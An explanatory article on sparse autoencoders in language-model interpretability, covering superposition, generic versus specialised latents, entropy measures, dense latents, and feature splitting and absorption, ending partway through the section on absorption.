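# Generic and specialised features in language models, and whether features form a true basis

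## What are features, and what would make them a basis?

In a neural network, a feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this word begins with S". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Features are the main unit of description in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what a model does by examining its internal computations. Some features are active in almost any text, others only in one narrow subject. Researchers disagree about whether the features they find are the model's own units or one useful description among several. Calling features a "true basis" means that they are the model's own units.

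### How a language model holds information

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of fixed length d and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write each layer as two additions to a running vector h (they leave out some rescaling steps):

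h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of that token and the ones before it, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Attention heads therefore carry information from one position in the text to another.

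The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length d. The classic nonlinear function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

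Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one property, so a list of neurons is not a list of the model's features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of those neurons was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active cannot tell which of the four is present.

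The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In its simple form, the hypothesis holds that each property has a direction in activation space, that the distance along the direction gives the strength of the property, and that properties present together add up:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is an activation, v₁ to vₘ are the feature directions, and a₁ to aₘ are their strengths on this input. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the output in the expected way. Both findings support the hypothesis, but Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples and regard it as a useful approximation rather than a universal law. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah pointed out that early statements of the hypothesis conflated the idea that a feature occupies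 a single dimension with the idea that features add and scale. He considered the second idea more fundamental because most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions.

The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that the model represents more features than the activation has dimensions, so m is larger than d. Elhage and colleagues proposed this in 2022 based on evidence from small trained models. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up a little of others.

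The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a small example of when it helps to store two features in one number. Suppose features f₁ and f₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other, and a model stores both as h = f₁ − f₂. The model reads f₁ as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise, and reads f₂ the same way from −h. This works unless both features are present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is. That happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand inputs if p is 0.01. The total expected error is 2p², compared with p for a model that stores one feature perfectly and always guesses 0 for the other, so sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. This result depends on the nonlinear readout, since a linear one recovers at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the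 features are.

Directions crowd each other less when there are more dimensions. The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap between any two directions in a set of a given size. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, that minimum is a cosine of only about 0.04, although an arrangement that achieves it may not exist. Under superposition, a neuron is one axis of the space, and many feature directions have some component along it. That would explain why a neuron can be active on both HTTP requests and Korean.

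Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, though. Shi and colleagues take two perpendicular feature directions that coincide with two neurons and rotate them by 45 degrees. Each neuron is now active for both features, but the directions still don't overlap and there are no more features than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues describe how training can favour a mixed neuron even without superposition. Suppose that a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token from four equally common, mutually exclusive features. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the prediction loss is about 0.8. If it is on for two, the loss falls to about 0.7. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it is still a hypothesis that superposition causes them.

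### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a long list, it should be possible to work backwards from many activations to the list. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a sparse code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an activation:

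z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is an activation: d numbers from one place in the model, for one token.
- E is the encoder matrix, with n rows and d columns, and b is a list of n constants.
- z is the sparse code: n numbers, none of them negative and most of them zero.
- D is the decoder matrix, with d rows and n columns. Each column is a direction in activation space.
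- c is a constant vector of length d, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

Together the n columns of D form the dictionary, and n is its width. A latent is one entry in the dictionary: a column of D together with the matching number in z. A latent fires when its number in z is above zero. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to reduce the average, over a very large number of activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

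The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty. The researcher chooses the number λ, which sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code. A direct count of the nonzero entries in z would not work as the penalty under gradient descent, because the count stays constant under almost every small change to z, so its gradient is almost always zero. Each column of D is also usually required to have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking the numbers in z and lengthening the columns to match. Several newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

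This procedure does not refer to meaning. Researchers label each latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. A related tool, the transcoder, uses the same kind of sparse code to predict an MLP block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reproduces a single activation.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons, and focused on the SAE with 4,096. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

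Both of these papers call the entries "features". The more cautious word "latent" is better, because researchers choose the number of entries in advance rather than deriving it from the model. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. As Shi and colleagues note, its team warned that many of its latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

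### Generic and specialised features

A specialised feature is active or has effects in a single narrow domain. A clear example is a latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of the texts on which it fires most strongly mention the bridge. Chanin and colleagues found an example of a generic feature in the small open model Gemma-2-2B, a latent that fires on words beginning with S. This property is very simple, but the latent is active across many domains because such words occur in recipes, contracts and computer code.

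Many latents fall between generic and specialised. In the 1-million-entry dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found one for transit infrastructure that fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. A latent also looks broader when the threshold for counting it as active is lower. The Golden Gate latent, for example, fires weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

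### Why a dictionary is not a basis in the ordinary sense

In linear algebra, a basis of a space is a set of vectors that span the space and are linearly independent. Spanning means that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of the basis vectors, and linear independence means that no basis vector is a weighted sum of the others. Each vector in the space can therefore be written as a weighted sum of the basis vectors in exactly one way, and every basis of a d-dimensional space has d members.

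An SAE dictionary normally has far more than d entries, which makes it overcomplete. Its entries cannot all be linearly independent, so it is not a basis. Bricken and colleagues use the word "basis" loosely in their phrase "overcomplete linear basis".

What goes missing is the single description. Take a space of two dimensions, a dictionary with the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2, and the activation (1,1). The dictionary offers a description with two terms,

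(1,1) = 1·(1,0) + 1·(0,1)

and another with one term,

(1,1) = √2·(1,1)/√2

There are also infinitely many mixtures of the two descriptions. For any number c between 0 and √2, the diagonal direction can have weight c and the other two directions weight 1 − c/√2 each. All of these reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the reconstruction loss is the same for each. The sparsity penalty, however, is proportional to the sum of the weights, which falls steadily as c grows, from 2 for the two-term description to about 1.41 for the one-term description.

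Now suppose that (1,0) stands for "French", (0,1) for "legal text" and the diagonal for "French legal text". The sparsity penalty is lower when one narrow entry describes French legal text than when two broad entries do. But the coordinates are the same whether the model represents two separate facts or one combined fact, so the lower penalty isn't evidence for either. A dictionary with only two entries can use the broad pair to describe all three kinds of text. A third entry makes room for the combination, which is one way a broad latent can give way to narrower ones as the dictionary grows (feature splitting).

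The neurons of an MLP block form a basis in the textbook sense, and the model computes with them, since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis and contrast it with the residual stream, where no operation singles out one set of axes. But the neurons are polysemantic, so researchers looked for alternatives. People who ask whether features form a true basis want more than the textbook definition requires.

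### The four claims in "true basis"

Leask and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (irreducible). Calling features a true basis usually also implies that the model itself computes in these units. These four claims are separate. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, are complete and (barring ties) unique, but their definition does not connect them to the model's computation. Conversely, a dictionary might not be unique even if every one of its latents affects the model's behaviour, because another dictionary might do equally well.

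A set of features is unique if the data and the training objective determine it, except for the order and scale of its entries. The direct test is to train several dictionaries on the same activations from different random seeds and count how many latents reappear. Mathematical work on identifiability studies the conditions under which any method could recover the directions that generated the data.

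A set of features is complete if nothing is missing. The variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct is one sign that something is missing, though it is a poor measure of how much the gap matters to behaviour. Olah described another sign in Anthropic's 2024 notes. A dictionary with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would suggest at least a hundred times as many features, most of them too rare for an SAE to find. He called these features a kind of dark matter. The estimate assumes that each place has its own feature. If the model represents a coffee shop by combining broader features, these extra features may not exist.

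That possibility is closely tied to irreducibility, the claim that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. A "French legal text" feature would be reducible if the model represented it as "French" plus "legal text". Researchers look for such cases by comparing small dictionaries with large ones, and by training a second SAE on the directions of the first to see whether they are sums of a few parts. An irreducible feature can also need more than one direction. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

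The claim that the model uses the features needs a different kind of evidence, because an SAE models only activations, not what later layers do with them. To test the claim, researchers remove a latent (ablation) or amplify it, and measure how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues got the expected changes from selected latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is good evidence that those directions matter but little evidence about the millions of others. A successful intervention also doesn't show that a direction is all the model uses to represent a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A single direction in the residual stream can push a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features, or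 whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, though they found it suggestive that similar features appeared in different models.

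## How can a generic feature be told from a specialised one?

A label such as "legal text" suggests how broad a latent is, but it only summarises the examples somebody looked at. Researchers can also measure breadth by counting how often a latent fires, how many different tokens it fires on, and how evenly its firing spreads over domains. They also test how removing the latent changes the output, and whether it tracks the same property in a new dataset. These measures often disagree, because a latent can be broad in one way and narrow in another.

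### Firing frequency

A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. A latent that is active on 3,000 of 100,000 tokens has a frequency of 3%.

A latent's frequency depends on how common a property is within each domain as well as on how many domains contain it. Suppose a tenth of a corpus is Python code. A latent that fires on every Python token and nowhere else has a frequency of 10%, while one that fires on one token in a thousand in every domain has a frequency of 0.1%. The specialised Python latent fires a hundred times as often as the generic one.

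Latents that fire often may also have little to do with subject matter. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) aimed to map the concepts of a specialist field. It first filtered the latents, because many of the most active ones reflected punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse.

Very rare latents are hard to classify because there is little data on them. If a latent fired five times in a sample, always in recipes, it may be specific to recipes, or the sample may be too small to show it firing elsewhere. Rare latents are also less likely to reappear in a dictionary trained from another random seed, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

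### Spread over domains

Shannon entropy measures how evenly something spreads over a set of categories. Divide the text into k domains, and let pᵢ be the share of a latent's firing that falls in domain i, so that the shares sum to one. The entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

A domain with a share of zero adds nothing to H. H is 0 if all the firing is in one domain, and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, if the firing is even across all k domains. The effective number of domains, 2^H, is the number of equally active domains that would give the same entropy.

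Take eight domains. A latent that fires evenly has a share of 1/8 in each, so

H = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits

and the effective number of domains is 2³ = 8. Now take a latent with 90% of its firing in one domain and the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining seven, which gives each of them a share of 1/70:

H = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 7 × (1/70) × log₂(1/70) ≈ 0.14 + 0.61 = 0.75 bits

The effective number of domains is now 2^0.75, or about 1.7. Both latents fire in all eight domains, so counting domains would not distinguish them.

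The shares should come from firing rates, not from raw counts. If one domain supplies 90% of the corpus and the other seven split the rest evenly, a latent that fires at the same rate everywhere also has 90% of its firing in one domain. Its raw counts give 0.75 bits, the same as for the specialised latent above. Researchers can correct this by dividing the latent's firing rate in each domain by the sum of its rates across all domains.

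The result also depends on how the researcher draws the domains. Suppose four of the eight are contracts, statutes, court rulings and patents. A latent that fires evenly on these four, and nowhere else, has an entropy of 2 bits and looks fairly broad. If the researcher merges them into one legal domain, its entropy falls to 0. The formula does not depend on how similar the categories are. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses entropy to describe how a latent's activity spreads over a model's layers, and notes the same limitation, since the result does not depend on the order of the layers.

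*AudioSAE* (2026), a study of audio models, uses thresholds instead of entropy. It assigns each latent to speech, music or other sounds by comparing how often it fires on each, and leaves latents that meet no threshold unassigned.

Even a latent that clearly belongs to one domain may not represent the subject of that domain. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a LessWrong post, describes a hobby project on GPT-2 Small that used ten short texts in each of seven categories, including Python code, mathematics and URLs. A latent's specialist score was the number of texts in one category that activated it strongly, minus the number of texts in all the other categories that did. Every category had a latent with a positive score at each of the four layers tested. But the mathematics latent fired on operators such as "+" and "=", and the Python latent on closing brackets, colons and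 keywords. The sample was tiny and the threshold arbitrary, so the project is more an illustration than evidence. Still, a latent for operators would fire on any text with enough of them, so how specialised it looked would depend on which texts were sampled.

### Entropy over tokens

The same formula gives token entropy when the categories are the entries in the model's vocabulary. Token entropy is low if a latent fires on a few different tokens and high if it fires on many.

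Studies compute each token's share differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts the positions where a latent fires, whereas *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) adds up the latent's activation on each token. Suppose a latent fires once on "wait" with strength 10, and once on each of ten other tokens with strength 1. Counting positions gives an entropy of 3.5 bits, or 11 effective tokens. Adding up activation gives "wait" half of the total, which lowers the entropy to 2.7 bits, or about 6 effective tokens.

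Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored written explanations of the latents by how well a language model could use them to predict where each latent fires. In many settings, these scores were similar for trained and random models. But token entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, which fits the idea that later layers represent properties less tied to particular words. In the random models, token entropy tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth.

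Heap and colleagues caution that token entropy does not directly measure abstractness. In one of their controls, they replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so nothing consistent connected a latent to a word. Token entropy was high throughout, even though there was no abstraction for a latent to pick up.

Position in the text can raise token entropy too. One latent in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fires at the beginning of sentences. Its token entropy is 6.32 bits, equivalent to about 80 equally common tokens, because sentences can begin with many different words. This high token entropy, combined with low entropy over positions, marks the latent as positional. Another latent in the same dictionary fires at the end of sentences, mostly on full stops and line breaks, and has a token entropy of only 1.45 bits. Sentences end in nearly every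 domain, so this latent fires on few distinct tokens but in many domains. A latent for legal language could instead fire on hundreds of different words, all of them in contracts.

### Effect when ablated

Frequency and entropy describe when a latent fires. To find out whether it matters to the output, researchers ablate it. At a token where the latent has strength a and decoder direction d, they change the residual stream h to

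h′ = h − a·d

The KL divergence is a common measure of a latent's effect on the next-token probabilities. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows the more they change. Measuring it in each domain shows whether the latent has effects across many domains or in only one.

A feature can also affect the scores of many possible next tokens or only a few. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposed measuring this with ablation sparsity, which is high if removing one latent changes the scores of only a few tokens.

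Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that what activates a latent can be quite different from what the latent does to the output. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens, and took the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. To get its output score, they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely its most promoted token became, adjusting for that token's rank.

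Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Latents with high input scores were typically in the first half of the layers, and those with high output scores were typically in the last third. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both, and few latents in any layer scored high on both. For example, a latent at layer 22 that promoted words for hair had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of zero, so the inputs that activate it would be a poor guide to how broad its effect is.

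Ablation results also depend on the tokens at which researchers measure them. A latent fires at many tokens, and researchers usually measure at the one where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, with small differences in training, so that each latent kept roughly the same meaning in all six. For Gemma-2-2B, a given latent had the same top token in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% by chance. When Noël measured each latent at each SAE's own top tokens, apparent differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects. When Noël used the same tokens for every SAE, that share was indistinguishable from zero. For Gemma-3-1B, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%.

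A single token is a weak test of a latent's breadth, even if every dictionary agrees on it. A generic latent may fire most strongly on a token from a recipe, and its effect there doesn't show what effect it has in a contract. A better test would sample tokens from each domain on which the latent fires. Researchers should also report whether they adjusted for the size of the vector they removed, because Noël found that this choice can reverse the result of a comparison. A small effect is also ambiguous, since other latents may carry the same information.

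### Four things that look generic

A latent that fires often and evenly across domains could be any of four quite different things:

- An abstract concept with many wordings, such as doubt. It should keep firing when someone rewrites the text without changing the meaning, and stop when the same words appear without the concept.
- A structural signal, such as the distance from the start of a sentence. It should keep firing when the subject changes but the layout stays the same.
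- An operation that the model applies to any content, such as copying an earlier word or making a prediction less confident. The texts on which it fires may have nothing in common, and the regularity is in its effect.
- A leftover latent that mixes unrelated things. Its examples fall into separate groups, and no single description covers either what activates it or what it does.

Frequency and domain entropy cannot separate these cases. Token entropy helps only a little, since all four can be high.

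The test for an abstract concept is hard to pass. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied it to latents that the usual methods would label "reasoning". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into the ordinary text. This made 45% to 90% of the latents more active, depending on the combination, if small effects are counted. In the 14 combinations of the main experiment, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the latents.

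Ma and colleagues then tested 248 of the latents that the inserted tokens had not affected. For each latent, they had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write text that contained no reasoning but would activate the latent, and paraphrase passages of reasoning so that the latent would not activate. None of the latents passed. The test was strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to look for counterexamples, and few detectors of any kind would pass it. The result also does not rule out that the models represent reasoning in a combination of many latents. But it shows that a latent can separate reasoning from other text quite well and still be a detector for openers such as "Let's break down".

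### Dense latents

Dense latents are an obvious place to look for generic features because they fire on a large share of all tokens. But SAE training is supposed to produce latents that fire rarely, so dense latents may be training artefacts, and some researchers have added penalties to get rid of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) investigated whether they are artefacts. Most of the study used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers (numbered 0 to 25), and Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer. It counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens.

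In the main experiment, at layer 25, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE and took the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They removed the part of each activation that lay in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. If the training procedure produced dense latents, the new SAE should have had a new set of them, but it had almost none. As a control, they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, and the SAE trained on those activations still had many dense ones. They found the same pattern with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents stabilised within roughly the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training would probably not remove them.

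This is good evidence that the activations contain something dense. It is weaker evidence about individual latents, because many different sets of directions span the same subspace. Sun and colleagues point out that because these latents are so often active together, they can reconstruct the activations even if each one is a mixture of the model's own dense features, without matching any of them.

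Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's number cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent i with every other latent j and took the largest value of

cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e is a latent's row in the encoder matrix, d is its decoder direction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The product is close to 1 when both cosines are close to −1, which means the two latents point in opposite directions. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but the study did not find such duplicates. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Counting both latents in an opposite pair as generic features would therefore count the same line twice.

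Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | Whichever of two topics is active in the current text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
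| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token; some regulate confidence | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in the 10 directions that the output matrix uses least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 most promoted, or most suppressed, tokens start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the current token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
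| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine with that direction above 0.75 |

Position latents are structural signals that did more than detect punctuation. Sun and colleagues tested for paragraph latents using the distance from the last line break, but these latents did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks, which suggests that they track real paragraph boundaries. It makes sense for a model to hold this information at every token, since whether a sentence is about to end always depends partly on it.

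Some nullspace latents seem to be part of an operation that lowers the model's confidence. Certain directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the output of the model's final matrix, yet a substantial part of the stream's length lies along them. Before applying this matrix, the model divides the whole vector by a number proportional to its length, so a large component along these directions shrinks the components that do affect the prediction and makes the prediction less confident. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents at layer 25, the predictions became more confident. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, which supports this explanation. About 40% of the dense latents at that layer were nullspace latents, but some of those tested had hardly any effect on confidence.

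Context-binding latents are harder to label because they seem to have no fixed subject. One pair at layer 12 divided a text about a casino into facts about the casino and the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one member of a pair and asked another language model which member's examples the continuation resembled. This judge labelled 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a pair may mark the current topic, whatever that topic is. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each latent instead represents one general property that is too abstract to describe easily.

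The dense latents change with depth. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10, and word-class latents also appear early. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers. Alphabet latents become dense only at the final layer, where 21 of them make up about 20% of all dense latents. The proportion of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues also measured the angles between the subspaces that the densest latents span at different layers. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. So a direction that is generic across texts at one depth may have no counterpart at another.

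More than half of the dense latents did not fit any class. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of them are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they had no reliable way to tell such mixtures from real dense features. The classes also come mainly from one small model, with one dictionary per layer.

### Transfer to new datasets

If a latent represents a general property, it should still track that property in datasets other than the one used to select it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this for answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information available. It used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31.

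They selected latents with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions in which the passage sometimes lacks the answer. They took each latent's value at the last token of the prompt and fitted a scale and a constant to predict whether the question was answerable. Their main results use the value before the activation function, which can carry information even when the latent does not fire. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which predict this from a weighted sum of all the numbers in the residual stream. On unseen SQuAD questions at layer 31, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. This gap is unsurprising because a probe has many more numbers to fit.

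Heindrich and colleagues then applied the same latents and probes, without refitting them, to four other datasets:

- IDK has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD. A few of the top latents performed as well as the probe.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The latents did badly.
- Equation has sums that are solvable unless they contain an undefined variable. Several latents and the probe did well.
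- Celebrity has questions about the age of a named person, who is either a well-known actor or invented. A few latents did well, but the probe did badly.

In the conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the latents' performance ranges from almost random to better than the probes. Results at layer 20 were generally worse. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference at layer 31, so the prompt's exact wording probably doesn't explain the failures on other datasets. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

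The transfer results don't support labelling the best latent "answerable question", though that label would have been reasonable from the SQuAD results alone. The latent may track something narrower that correlates with answerability in SQuAD, such as a match between the question and a phrase in the passage. That would help with questions about passages but not with recognising an actor's name. Selecting the best of 131,000 latents on one dataset makes such a coincidence more likely.

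The model may have a general representation of answerability even when a latent fails to transfer between datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found latents with more than 80% accuracy in every one, but at layer 20 the good latents for BoolQ, Equation and Celebrity differed from those found with SQuAD. The model might recognise unanswerable questions in several separate ways, or it might have one general feature that the dictionary has divided among narrower latents. Heindrich and colleagues suggest this feature splitting and unsuitable training objectives as causes of the poor transfer. Some of the failures could also come from the fitted constant. If all of a latent's values shifted in a new dataset, it could still rank answerable questions above unanswerable ones but classify them inaccurately. A measure based on ranking would detect this, but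 the main comparison used accuracy.

The probes also failed unevenly, and their accuracy on the new datasets varied a lot with the sample of SQuAD questions used to train them, so sparse dictionaries cannot be the only cause of this. Larger groups of latents resembled the probes more closely than single latents did. Heindrich and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that a probe learns a specialised direction composed of more general latents. On that reading, some of the latents that make up the answerability probe would be more general than the label "answerability" suggests.

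## Why does a larger dictionary turn broad features into narrow ones?

Heindrich and colleagues suspected that their dictionary had split one general answerability feature into several narrower latents. This happens to many properties, and much of the cause is how researchers train SAEs. Researchers choose the width of the dictionary, how few latents may fire on each token, and the text that supplies the activations, and these choices can turn one broad latent into many narrow ones even though the model stays the same.

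### Feature splitting

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in the dictionary with 1 million entries, two in the dictionary with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. The ones in the larger dictionaries pointed in similar directions to the original and had related but more specific meanings.

An example shows why the extra entries in a larger dictionary become narrower latents. Let p, c₁ and c₂ be mutually perpendicular unit vectors for San Francisco, its landmarks and its transport. Suppose that every token about the city has activation p + c₁ or p + c₂, and that the two are equally common.

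- With one entry, the best direction lies midway between the two activations, and the squared error on these tokens is 0.5.
- With two entries, p + c₁ and p + c₂ can each have their own latent. The error is zero, and only one latent fires per token.
- With three entries, p, c₁ and c₂ can each have a latent. The error is again zero, but two latents fire on every token, which raises the sparsity penalty, as in the earlier example of French legal text.

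The second entry therefore splits the broad latent, and a third would not restore it. The two narrow directions still share p as a component, but no latent fires for the city in general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for punctuation. A dictionary may have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that category.

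Some new entries represent concepts that the smaller dictionary missed. The two larger Claude dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents, but the smallest had none near its San Francisco latent. Such entries may be the minority, though. Bussmann and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who doubled a dictionary's size and found that only about a third of the latents were new in this sense.

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In each of their three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of latents that ever fired in their sample. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once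 in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion such latents for an even chance of getting its own.

Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. As with Olah's coffee shops, the model may represent the others by combining broader features. For example, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

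Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, also found more splitting in sparser dictionaries, where fewer latents fire per token. They measured the precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of correct cases on which it fires) of latents for the first letter of a word. These latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparser dictionaries, and the reverse in less sparse ones. No single setting was best for all letters, and a rare letter such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries.

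Some splits do little harm. One Gemma Scope dictionary had separate latents for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and words that begin with a capital "L". Anyone who needs a general detector for the letter can combine the two. To find such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

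### Absorption

After a complete split, the dictionary has no general latent. Absorption is harder to notice because a latent that looks general remains, but it doesn't activate in some of the cases it seems to cover.

Suppose a parent property, such as "starts with S", occurs on 5% of tokens. A child property, such as being the word "short", occurs on 0.5%, always together with the parent. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors for the parent and the child. A token with only the parent property has the activation p, and a token with both has p + c.

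If each property has its own latent, the parent latent fires on 5% of tokens and the child latent on 0.5%. The mean number of active latents is 0.050 + 0.005 = 0.055 per token.

Now make two changes. Change the child's decoder direction from c to p + c, so that it carries the parent's content too, and change the parent's encoder row from p to p − c. The parent latent then has these values:

parent only: (p − c)·p = 1

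parent and child: (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

When both properties are present, the parent latent does not fire and the child latent supplies p + c. The reconstruction is still perfect in both cases. The parent latent now fires on 4.5% of tokens and the child latent on 0.5%, so the mean number of active latents falls to 0.050.

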